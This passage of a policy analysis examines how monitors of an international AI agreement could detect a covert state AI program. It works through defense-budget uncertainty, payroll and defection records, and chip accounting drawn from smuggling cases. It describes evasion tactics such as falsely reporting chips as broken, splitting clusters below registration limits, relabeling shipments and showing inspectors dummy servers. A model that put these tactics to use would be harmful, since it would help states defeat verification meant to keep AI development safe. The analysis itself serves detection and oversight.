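China is the most closely studied current case. Its official defense budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, or $276.7 billion, but few people outside the country think this is complete. Air Force Times' *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's latest annual report as describing a "broad consensus" on the point. The report put true spending 32 to 63 percent above the official figure, which would mean $365 billion to $451 billion for the 2026 budget.

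Other estimates go much higher:

| Estimate | Year of spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 2025 | 246.5 |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) | 2025 | 335.5 |
| International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) | 2025 | 341 |
| Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham | 2024 | 471 |
| American Enterprise Institute | 2022 | 711 |

The estimates differ partly because analysts add different items to the official budget, such as the Armed Police, the coast guard, military research, the space program and veterans' benefits. SIPRI (2021) found the same disagreement in earlier figures. For 2019, the official budget was about $175 billion, while the Pentagon estimated $200 billion and SIPRI estimated $261 billion.

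Another cause, the conversion from yuan to dollars, accounts for much of the gap between the SIPRI and IISS figures and the two higher ones below them. A yuan buys more haircuts and concrete in China than its market value in dollars would buy in the United States, so some analysts convert at *purchasing power parity*, a rate that equalizes the price of similar goods in two countries. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) show how much the choice of rate matters in *Estimating China's Defense Spending*. In 2017 a dollar was worth 6.8 yuan on the market, 4.2 yuan at the parity rate for the whole economy, and 9.3 yuan at the parity rate for machinery and equipment. An order of 6.8 billion yuan for servers would come to $1 billion at the first rate, $1.6 billion at the second and $0.7 billion at the third.

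Fravel and colleagues argue that the highest estimates apply the buying-power rate for the whole economy to advanced weapons, which makes China's equipment look much more expensive than it was. They also say that such estimates add items to China's total but not to America's. The American Enterprise Institute's figure of $711 billion, described in Newsweek's *'True Size' of China's Military Budget Could Match US Spending*, includes both an adjustment for buying power and spending left out of the official budget. Fravel and colleagues' own estimate uses a separate rate for each kind of spending. It is about 1.4 times its value at the market exchange rate, which would therefore be roughly $336 billion, close to what SIPRI and the IISS found for the following year.

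This means that much of the disagreement has nothing to do with hidden money, and an analyst looking for a covert program can avoid that part by working in yuan. The disagreement about what China leaves out of its budget is smaller but still large compared with the cost of a program. The Pentagon's 2024 report had put the understatement at 40 to 90 percent, according to the Heritage Foundation's *China's Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think*. If the percentages from both reports are applied to the official budget for 2024, the midpoint falls by about $41 billion from one report to the next, which is three times the yearly cost of building the larger program.

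### Would a covert program be visible?

A simple test is to divide the yearly cost of the program by the uncertainty of the best outside estimate of the state's spending:

visibility ratio = yearly cost of the program / uncertainty of the estimate

Suppose errors follow a bell curve and the uncertainty is one standard deviation, the typical size of an error. If an analyst raised an alarm whenever a state's estimated spending was more than two standard deviations above the expected level, about 2 percent of checks would give a false alarm. The analyst would catch a real program 16 percent of the time at a visibility ratio of 1, 50 percent at a ratio of 2, and 84 percent at a ratio of 3. A ratio of about 3 is therefore a reasonable standard for calling a program visible.

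The Pentagon's estimate for China in 2026 is $408 billion, plus or minus $43 billion, or about 10.5 percent. The table treats that margin as one standard deviation and applies the same percentage to two imaginary states.

| Military spending | Uncertainty | Ratio while building 500,000 H100e | Ratio while building 100,000 H100e | Ratio while running 500,000 H100e, with chips and building already owned |
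|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $5.3 billion | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| $300 billion | $32 billion | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| China, $408 billion | $43 billion | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Only a middle power that built the larger program would come close to being visible. For China, the alarm would go off about 5 percent of the time if the larger program existed and 2 percent of the time if there were no program. The likelihood ratio would be about 2 for the larger program, which is very weak evidence, and about 1.2 for the smaller one.

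SIPRI and the IISS both work mainly from public sources and can miss the same hidden spending, so the difference of only $5.5 billion between their figures for 2025 doesn't show that either is accurate. If that difference were the true uncertainty, the ratio for the larger program in China would be 2.5. Year-to-year stability doesn't show accuracy either, as the CIA's fairly stable estimates before 1976 illustrate.

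In other respects the table makes detection look too easy. It assumes that the analyst knows how much the state would have spent without the program, and that the government adds the cost to its budget instead of cutting something else. China's official defense budget grew by about 130 billion yuan, or $19 billion, between 2025 and 2026. One annual increase of that size could pay for the larger program without cuts elsewhere. The money might also be outside the military budget. CSIS puts military spending at 5.1 percent of Chinese government expenditure, which implies total expenditure of about $6.6 trillion. Even an estimate of that total accurate to within 1 percent could be off by $66 billion.

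Comparing one year with the next would help, because an item missing from every year's estimate doesn't affect the change. If analysts could measure the yearly change in China's military spending to within 2 percent of the total, the uncertainty would fall to about $8 billion and the ratio for the larger program would rise to 1.7. The CIA's failure to notice several years of flat weapons spending suggests that 2 percent is optimistic. Access to a single agency's budget would help far more. Within a budget the size of the NSA's in 2013, even the smaller program would have a ratio of 5 if analysts could predict the agency's spending to within 5 percent.

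### Asking states to declare their spending

An agreement could try to reduce the uncertainty by requiring states to report what they spend. The United Nations has tried this with military budgets. In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10 percent and use part of the savings for development aid. Checking such a cut required a common definition of military spending and a way to adjust for inflation and price differences. Expert groups worked on these problems for years, and in 1980 the General Assembly adopted a standard reporting form.

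The promised cuts never followed, and the Soviet Union did not fill in the form for most of the 1980s. A 10 percent cut in the official Soviet budget for 1970 would have been 1.8 billion rubles. The CIA's revised estimate for 1975 had a range of 5 billion, so even the CIA could not have detected a cut of that size from its own figures.

The UN still uses the form for its Report on Military Expenditures. Governments take part voluntarily and choose how much detail to give. China joined in 2007, and CSIS found that the UN had only short Chinese reports for eight fiscal years between 2006 and 2024. Nobody inspects the accounts behind the reports, so a government could give the UN the same misleading budget line it gave its own legislature.

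A declaration would be more useful if it covered purchases of computing equipment and named the suppliers. An inspectorate could then compare it with the sales records of foreign firms, which the state can't edit. It couldn't check purchases from the state's own chipmakers this way. A false declaration could still help an official who wanted to expose the program. A single internal document that contradicted it would be evidence of a breach, so the official wouldn't need to know the state's total spending.

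## Payroll and recruitment

A state running a covert program would have to recruit staff and keep paying them. The cost estimate assumed 500 researchers and engineers at $400,000 each. Evidence from companies that work openly provides a check on both numbers.

### How many people, at what pay

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. That staff estimate may already be too low. Anthropic alone grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, although that count includes sales and office staff (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*). Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions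 on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI.

A program of 500 people would be a small laboratory with no customers. With 2,000 people, it could pursue several lines of research at once.

Much of the pay at American laboratories is in shares. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's average stock compensation at $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. Employees also receive salaries, which Dagens' *OpenAI salaries revealed* lists as $245,000 to $685,000 for research scientists. Anthropic's personnel costs were $1.711 billion between July and September 2026, or over $100,000 per employee a month (Hale, 2026). *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* reports that about $1.1 billion of that was stock. The rest, which would normally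 include payroll taxes and benefits as well as salaries, comes to about $460,000 per employee a year.

The Chinese figures are less reliable. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) quotes a headhunter who said that new PhDs from leading universities get 2 to 3 million yuan a year (about $300,000 to $450,000 at 6.7 yuan to the dollar), and the best get 8 to 9 million. No company has confirmed these figures.

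State pay for secret work is harder to establish, so the table uses an assumed figure of $60,000 a year, including overheads. The last row adds an assumed salary of $400,000 to OpenAI's average stock compensation.

| Yearly pay per person | 500 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| State salary, $60,000 | $30 million | $120 million |
| Chinese market, new PhDs, $370,000 | $185 million | $740 million |
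| American market without stock, $460,000 | $230 million | $920 million |
| American market with stock, $1.9 million | $950 million | $3.8 billion |

A secret program can't offer shares, so the last row applies only if the state pays their equivalent in cash. The earlier assumption of $400,000 looks reasonable if the state pays market salaries, but far too high if it doesn't. At state salaries, 500 people would account for only 2 to 3 percent of the smaller program's yearly cost.

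The range in pay also makes it hard to estimate headcount from a payroll total. Unexplained salaries of $200 million could cover about 100 people at OpenAI's pay levels or more than 3,000 on state pay.

### The records that hiring leaves

Most of the useful records would be inside the suspected state:

| Record | What it could reveal | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers | Many similar payments from one account on the same day | The state's own banks and regulator; a foreign regulator if the money goes through a bank it supervises; an intelligence service with access to the bank |
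| Income tax and social insurance | The employer's name, the salaries and the number of staff | The state's own tax and insurance offices; inspectors, if the agreement opens the files; a foreign tax office, if a recruit still owes tax there |
| Housing and relocation payments | Specialists moving to the same town | Landlords and removal firms; foreign banks, if a recruit moves from abroad |
| Recruitment agency fees | The skills the client wants and the people the agency approached | The agency and its bank; candidates, who may talk to an intelligence service |
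| Job advertisements | Skills, location and date | Anyone, including open-source researchers |
| Contracts with a university or firm that acts as nominal employer | Payments for vaguely described research, or more staff than the known work requires | The employer's managers and auditors; inspectors with access to its books; open-source researchers, if the contract is public |

Lawful employers disclose a lot about pay and hiring. The OpenAI salaries above come from filings that the United States requires when a company hires foreign workers, and Dagens found more than 60 overseas recruits in the filings for the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI's British subsidiary filed accounts for 2025 showing an average of 110 employees, £87.3 million in wages and £168 million in stock awards, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026).

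Even these accounts don't show what the staff do. OpenAI's London office also employs sales, marketing and government affairs teams, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), so an outsider can't tell how many of the 110 are researchers. A government running a covert program could also exempt the organization that employs its staff from filing anything.

Recruiting abroad is riskier for the state because some candidates will refuse and may talk about the offer. In the 1990s Iran tried to hire scientists who had worked on Soviet biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* cites a New York Times report that Iran offered as much as $5,000 a month, when even senior scientists in Russia were not receiving their average salaries of $100. Most refused, but Russian scientists told the newspaper that at least five colleagues had accepted. *Bioweapons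 from Russia* also reports that foreign governments enlisted scientists who stayed in Russia, so there was no move for anyone to notice. AI research is at least as easy to do remotely as biological weapons research.

### Why high pay is a weak sign

Suppose a military research institute lends 100 engineers to a covert program but keeps them on its own payroll. Their salaries, tax payments and insurance records stay the same, so those records are equally likely whether or not the program exists, which means they have a likelihood ratio of 1. The state can reward the engineers without a large bank transfer by giving them military rank, honors or an apartment it already owns.

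Secondment would be harder at an AI company that inspectors already monitor. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors in such companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at nuclear power plants since 1978. An auditor could ask why 40 people on the payroll never came to work. But a military institute that had never declared any AI research would have no auditor.

High pay is also common at lawful employers, at least for now. If an agreement banned frontier research, Scher expects the total effort spent on it to fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Many specialists would then be looking for work, and lawful pay would probably fall. A million-dollar salary for an AI researcher would become much more suspicious, but a covert program would have less need to offer one.

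### Would anyone notice the departures?

A specialist's departure can be noticeable even if the new salary is hidden. Colleagues may wonder why someone well paid has left for a job they won't describe, and competitors may already have been trying to hire the same person. Leaving can also mean giving up valuable stock. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic had $23.7 billion in restricted stock costs still to record, mostly for shares that staff had yet to earn. That averages about $4.5 million per employee, although the distribution is probably very uneven. Someone who gave up that much for an unnamed employer would attract attention.

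Specialists already change jobs so often that a few extra departures would be hard to spot. Meta hired 778 research scientists in one year and lost 785, according to figures that 宁 cites. If another 50 had left for a covert program, departures would have risen by about 6 percent. In the same figures, Anthropic's researchers had been in their jobs for a median of only 0.8 years, partly because the company was growing so fast.

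It would be more informative to look for people who leave a company and don't reappear at another one, in published research or at conferences. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips. An intelligence service could plausibly track that many people, and inspectors could interview them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

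An agreement would make researchers harder to track, because it would push thousands of them into new careers just when monitors most needed to notice the few who had disappeared. Tracking would also miss people who never worked at a known company, so it would work best against a state that had to recruit established specialists, and much less well against one that could train graduates and draw on its own institutes.

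### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union hid a far larger workforce than a covert AI program would need. It signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and set up Biopreparat a year later. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes the organization as a civilian pharmaceutical and vaccine company that served as cover for weapons work at about 40 facilities.

Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later said that the whole program employed about 70,000 people. *Issues in Science and Technology* gives his breakdown as 40,000 people at Biopreparat (including about 9,000 scientists and engineers), roughly 15,000 at military institutes and about 10,000 under the agriculture ministry. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives a lower total of 25,000 to 32,000. Even that total is at least 50 times the size of a 500-person AI program.

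Biopreparat's payroll would have shown little that contradicted its cover story. About half of its staff worked on cures and antidotes, according to FAS, so it had a real civilian function. Even a complete list of salaries at Vladimir Pasechnik's laboratory would have shown biologists working at a biological laboratory. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), the laboratory nominally developed vaccines and crop protection, while his superiors had him develop equipment and production methods for weapons.

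Foreign governments learned the full scale of the program only after Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and Alibek to the United States in 1992. The discovery depended on people who knew what the work was for, and a smaller program has fewer of them. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If each insider is equally likely to defect in any year, the chance of at least one defection is

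chance = 1 − e^(−r × N × T)

where N is the number of insiders, T is the number of years and r is the yearly rate per person. Biopreparat operated for 16 years before Pasechnik left. If it had 9,000 scientists and engineers throughout, the rate was one defection per 144,000 person-years. At that rate, 500 people working for five years would produce a defector with a probability of only 1.7 percent, and 2,000 people with a probability of 6.7 percent.

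A single defection is a very poor basis for estimating a rate, and the Soviet Union made it unusually hard to leave. If modern specialists were ten times as likely to defect, the probabilities would be 16 and 50 percent. Asylum for specialists' families and rewards for informants could raise these probabilities further. Defectors may well go to a foreign government, as Pasechnik did, so an inspectorate might hear about the program second-hand. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

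### Can AI systems replace the staff?

AI systems that do research could shrink the workforce further. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic told prospective investors that its Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. It also told them that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

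These figures come from Anthropic itself, which has an interest in making them look impressive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, describes automated AI research as the core of the company's business plan. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more research, because someone still has to choose the experiments and judge the results. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold while its models took over most of the coding. That gives no sign yet of a shrinking payroll, though it doesn't prove that research needs more people, since a fast-growing business also hires for sales and support.

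If AI makes a share s of the work g times faster, the number of people still needed is

people needed = N × (1 − s + s/g)

If coding took half of a 500-person team's time and became 45 times faster, the team would still need about 256 people. If coding took 80 percent of the time, it would need about 109. Both estimates probably overstate the savings, because they assume that 45 times as much code means 45 times as much useful work.

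Even the smaller cut would roughly halve the number of potential defectors. It would also shift spending from salaries to computing, because automated researchers run on chips and electricity. Scher thinks automation could hurt verification, because AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, but could also help, because monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections.

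A program that rented a foreign company's model would leave payment and usage records with that company, though the company might not recognize the customer. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. A state that ran a capable model on its own hidden chips would avoid leaving those records.

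## Tracing AI chips

A covert program could operate with a few hundred people, but it would need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and only a few companies can supply them. In chip accounting, analysts start from those suppliers' records and try to identify the chips they can't locate.

### How to count missing chips

The calculation for one country is

missing chips = chips acquired − chips at known sites − chips broken or scrapped

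Suppose suppliers' records show that a country has acquired a million AI chips. Inspectors count 930,000 at declared sites, and the owners say that 40,000 have broken, which leaves 30,000 missing. All three numbers could be wrong. If their typical errors are 20,000, 5,000 and 10,000 chips, and the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the remainder is

√(20,000² + 5,000² + 10,000²) ≈ 23,000 chips

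A gap of 30,000 chips could easily be a counting mistake. If analysts raised an alarm only when the gap exceeded twice the typical error, as in the budget test, the threshold would be 46,000 chips. In a country with ten million chips and the same percentage errors, the threshold would be 460,000, nearly the size of the larger covert program.

Serial numbers would reduce the error a great deal. If the manufacturer listed every chip it sold and inspectors scanned every chip they found, analysts could identify each chip that was unaccounted for and its last known buyer. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) recommends a register of this kind for controlled chips outside the United States, backed by random inspections. No government kept such a register when most of today's chips were sold, so analysts have to reconstruct the records of those sales from invoices.

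A state could hide working AI chips by reporting them as broken, so inspectors would need to see the broken chips. If a state with a million chips reported that 4 percent failed each year when only 3 percent did, it could remove 10,000 working chips a year from the count. Outsiders would struggle to dispute the reported rate, because even researchers at MIRI who study the problem know of no good estimate of how long AI chips last.

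Small sets of chips are another gap. The 2025 draft agreement requires registration only above 16 H100e, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how a cheat could train a model on thousands of chips kept in groups below that limit. MIRI has since proposed also registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. It calculates that this would nearly double the cheat's costs and require five times as many sites. Lawful owners of a few chips would still not report them, so the accountants would have to estimate the number of those chips too.

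The best public example of chip accounting concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found servers holding about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports, is too large to be ordinary miscounting.

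This still doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the missing chips. Some may have been in storage. According to a letter from Senator Cotton's office, American officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

### The records and their errors

Analysts have to piece together the number of chips acquired from several kinds of record:

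| Record | What it can show | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' and resellers' sales | Model, quantity and declared buyer | The buyer may be a front company, and later resales may not appear |
| Customs declarations | Type of goods, value and declared destination | Shippers can misdescribe the goods, and a declaration for a server may not name the chips inside |
| Two countries' figures for the same trade | Goods that left one country but never reached the other | The countries may value, date or classify the goods differently |
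| Indictments | Companies, dates and sums of money | The allegations may be false, and prosecutors often give a dollar value instead of a chip count |
| Tenders | What a public body wants to buy | The body may never receive the chips, or may list them inside a much larger order |

Comparing two countries' trade figures works well when only one side's record of a shipment is false, but it can miss chips that are re-exported under a false label. In a recent California case, a packing list showed 27 servers with H100 chips going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. An accomplice later told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China. If the servers did land in Kuala Lumpur first, American exports and Malaysian imports would agree. CNAS notes that Chinese sellers have told reporters they relabel such shipments as tea or toys. If both customs offices recorded the second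 leg as toys, the Malaysian and Chinese figures would agree too.

Import and export figures differ even when both countries report honestly, because importing countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of goods and exporting countries usually don't. A gap of a few percent is normal in the computer trade, and it could conceal thousands of chips when the trade is worth billions of dollars.

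### How much smuggling became public

The smuggling of American chips into China is the best available test of these records, because the buyers wanted large numbers of advanced chips, the sellers had to hide the destination, and investigators have had several years to look.

Epoch collected the public allegations of diverted or missing chips in 2024 and 2025, mostly from indictments and investigative journalism. These allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch estimates the true total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The public allegations therefore cover about 43 percent of the central estimate, 97 percent of the low end and 18 percent of the high end.

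Epoch reached its estimate in two ways. One starts with the allegations, discounts them for false reports and for chips that never arrived, and divides the result by the share of smuggling that investigators probably detect:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that is true and reached China / detection rate

As a rough calculation, suppose that China received three-quarters of the chips in the largest case, half of those missing from Megaspeed, and all of those in the smaller cases. That makes about 190,000 H100e. If reporting is 80 percent accurate, which is Epoch's middle value, about 150,000 remain. A detection rate of 25 percent then gives a total of about 610,000. Epoch's full simulation, which varies all these inputs, has a median of 530,000.

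The detection rate matters most in Epoch's calculation, and nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch based its figure partly on studies of tax evasion, where about 25 percent of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where 33 percent are. Citing the calculation as evidence that investigators catch a quarter of chip smuggling would be circular, because Epoch assumed that rate.

Its other method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found about 70 to 100 distributors in 2024. For that year Epoch used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It also assumed that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, since some buyers arrange their own imports. This method gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It doesn't depend on the detection rate, so the rough agreement between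 the two results is encouraging, but both intervals are so wide that they were very likely to overlap anyway.

Similar estimates from other researchers are not fully independent of Epoch's. Epoch's count of sellers uses a model from CNAS, whose median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, projected the CNAS estimate forward to reach 452,000 H100e. An error in CNAS's assumptions about sellers could therefore affect all three estimates. As a more direct check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considers those claims unreliable.

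Two cases make up 89 percent of the documented total. The servers that prosecutors say left through the American manufacturer Super Micro account for about 141,000 H100e, and Megaspeed's missing chips for 111,000. Without these cases, investigators and journalists would have documented less than 5 percent of the smuggling that Epoch estimates.

Forecasters also underestimated the scale of the trade. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird estimated that a large-scale effort by buyers linked to China could smuggle 5,500 advanced chips in 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000. However, Grunewald and Aird described the right method, expecting the largest volumes to come from real cloud companies that served as fronts and ordered in bulk from manufacturers. Officials suspect that Megaspeed was such a company.

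### What open trade data miss

Researchers without access to police files or company accounts find far less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. If half of Epoch's 280,000 chips for 2025 arrived in the second half of the year, C4ADS found one chip for every 2,500 that arrived in those six months.

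C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 430 H100s at the legal mid-2025 price. That is less than 0.1% of Epoch's estimate.

These results are much too small to measure the trade, and C4ADS doesn't present them as a measurement. It counted only chips listed by name in the documents, so it would have missed an order for "servers" or a crate labeled as toys. Private companies, probably the largest buyers, don't have to publish tenders. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that even public purchases can be hard to find because the chips are often part of large orders with many products and vendors. For example, a state research institute bought four A100s as part of a "refined communications management platform".

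Tenders can also overstate what a buyer received. In one of C4ADS's examples, a university requested two restricted A800 chips and ten gaming cards to help control a container terminal remotely, but the request had not yet led to a contract. Costello (2026), at the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Military units had tried to obtain Nvidia hardware in about 500 instances, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, which summarizes reporting by The New York Times. That figure counts attempts, so a unit that failed to get a chip and advertised again could appear twice.

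Many of the military's procurement notices named Nvidia products and appeared in official channels, which shows that a state may not bother to hide purchases when it has no strong reason to. Under an agreement it would have a strong reason, and it could order its military to stop publishing the notices.

### What exposed the smugglers, and how long it took

The most productive evidence came from suppliers, banks and private messages, and it usually came late:

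| Case | Alleged scale | Earliest known sign or main evidence | Time to public action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers | The US Commerce Department held up shipments to a suspected front company | About 29 months from the start of the scheme to the charges in March 2026 |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million of servers | Bank records, emails and shipping papers; the original tip is not public | About three years from the first exports to an arrest in October 2026 |
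| Megaspeed | 50,000 missing chips | US concern in 2024 that the company was helping Chinese buyers | About two years from the start of the investigation to a trade blacklisting |

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse a company co-founder, a sales manager and a contractor of conspiring to send servers to China through a front company. The indictment alleges that the front company had nowhere to store or use the number of servers it bought. A supplier could have noticed this by comparing the orders with the buyer's floor space.

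Ting-Wei Sun, a Super Micro contractor, helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to see the real ones, which were already in China, according to the indictment described in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. Super Micro is not a defendant. The case matters for estimates of chips at known sites because inspectors who count boxes, without checking serial numbers and switching machines on, can include chips that have gone elsewhere.

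Prosecutors in California accuse Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, of a simpler scheme. He allegedly told manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, then hired freight companies to send the servers to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. The buyers allegedly included the Chinese government, so this case is the closest of the three to a covert state purchase. The exports ended in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, so Lui's customers would have had the chips for well over a year before his arrest.

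Megaspeed's case moved slowly even after officials knew which company to investigate. Raj reports in *Explained* that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. The department didn't blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026. Cases outside the United States also involve false buyers. Singapore charged three people with fraud in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million, and prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China.

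Delays of two or three years would be very damaging under an agreement. At the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier, 100,000 H100e could perform about 10^27 operations in a year, a thousand times the limit in the 2025 draft. A prosecution that began 29 months after the first shipment might establish exactly how a state got its chips, but only long after the state had finished training.

Governments have started to collect better data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Malaysia also plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*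 (2026). An analyst could then compare a company's imports with its declared chips every quarter, without the kind of investigation that the Megaspeed comparison required.

### From smugglers to a state program

Most of the differences between a covert program and this trade would make the program harder to trace. The known buyers were mostly commercial, and their suppliers needed to find customers. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertised online and talked to reporters, who could then count them. A ministry that bought through one trusted broker would leave reporters without these sources. One of Epoch's two methods depends on that visible market.

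A state might also not need to smuggle chips. From December 2025 to May 2026, the American government approved exports of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional data in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Not all of those chips may have been delivered, but a ninth of them would be about 100,000. If a state took that many from their lawful owners before an agreement and left them out of its declaration, every foreign sales record would still be accurate. Analysts would discover the problem only when the owners couldn't produce the chips.

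In other respects, chips were harder to trace in the smuggling cases than they would be under an international agreement. The United States pursued these cases with a small enforcement agency, whose whole budget CNAS put at $191 million, and the countries along the smuggling route had different rules. If all the major chip-producing countries had joined an agreement, a sale to an unmonitored buyer would break the law in each of them. Manufacturers would also have more reason to ask questions about their buyers. The $120 million smuggled order mentioned earlier was for a Chinese appliance company, and its size led Nvidia staff to inspect the site to check that the equipment was properly installed. Under an agreement, they could use the same visit to find out who was using the equipment.

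Making several purchases would also give investigators more chances to detect one. If a state bought through ten unconnected brokers and each had a 25 percent chance of exposure, investigators would have a 94 percent chance of catching at least one. But they might mistake that broker for an ordinary smuggler, and one broker would know about only a tenth of the chips.

Tracing a sale doesn't locate the chips. If a broker admits that he sent 200 servers to China, investigators know the country and perhaps a delivery address, but the buyer can move the servers the next day. CNAS recommends software that would let an owner prove a chip is not in a forbidden country. One technique measures how quickly a chip answers messages from servers at known places, since a fast reply can't have come from far away. Scher and Thiergart warn that an owner who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.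 A chip in a hidden, disconnected cluster wouldn't answer at all, which would usefully keep it on the list of missing chips but wouldn't reveal its location.

### Should monitors track chips or look for data centers?

Scher and Thiergart argue that monitors should put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret data centers. They doubt that monitors could reliably find a site with 5,000 chips, because it needs so little power. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. At that rate, the computing done by a 6 MW cluster would need only 1.5 MW three years later. A state could also use an existing data center, since the world already had about 500 with more than 10 MW.

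They also point out that most data centers have nothing to do with advanced AI, citing a 2024 estimate that put AI's share of data center electricity below 20 percent. That share has probably risen since, but inspectors who checked every large site would still visit many irrelevant ones. Some of these would house secret government networks that no state would willingly open to them. AI chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate, and nearly all of them come from fewer than 20 factories.

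The argument is weaker for old chips than for new ones, because monitors would need to find the old ones before tracking them, and some would be in the hidden buildings that Scher and Thiergart think are hard to detect. Monitors would need satellites, power data and informants to help with the first count of old chips. Scher and Thiergart partly accept this and recommend monitoring both chips and data centers.

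A member of MIRI's technical governance team writes that "nobody knows" how many chips would escape the monitors, but guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e. The author expects some to be chips that owners hid before the agreement and others to be gaming chips that a cheat bought and modified, though monitors would have a good chance of noticing the latter. If each of the world's 20.2 million leading chips counted as one H100e, the guess would be right only if monitors found between 97.5 and 99.95 percent of them.

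The upper end would be enough for the larger covert program, and even the lower end could cross the draft's training limit within days. Even if the hidden stock shrinks as chips wear out, which the author hopes will happen, it could still become more capable. If a tenth of the chips failed in a year while training methods became three times as efficient, the remaining chips could do 2.7 times as much useful work as the full stock could at the start.

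### When a state makes its own chips

All the cases above involve American chips that crossed a border. Chips that a state-owned factory delivers within its own country leave no foreign sales or customs records, so analysts must estimate how many the factory could have made.

Chips that appear to be domestic may have been made abroad. CNAS notes that both the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and Taiwan's TSMC had made Huawei's Ascend AI chips. TSMC's production records would therefore cover some chips that later appeared in China under a Chinese brand. In 2024, TSMC alerted the US government to a possible breach of US rules and came under investigation itself. The new US rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign factories in this way.

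For chips made entirely at home, a factory's output is roughly

finished chips = wafers × chips per wafer × share that work

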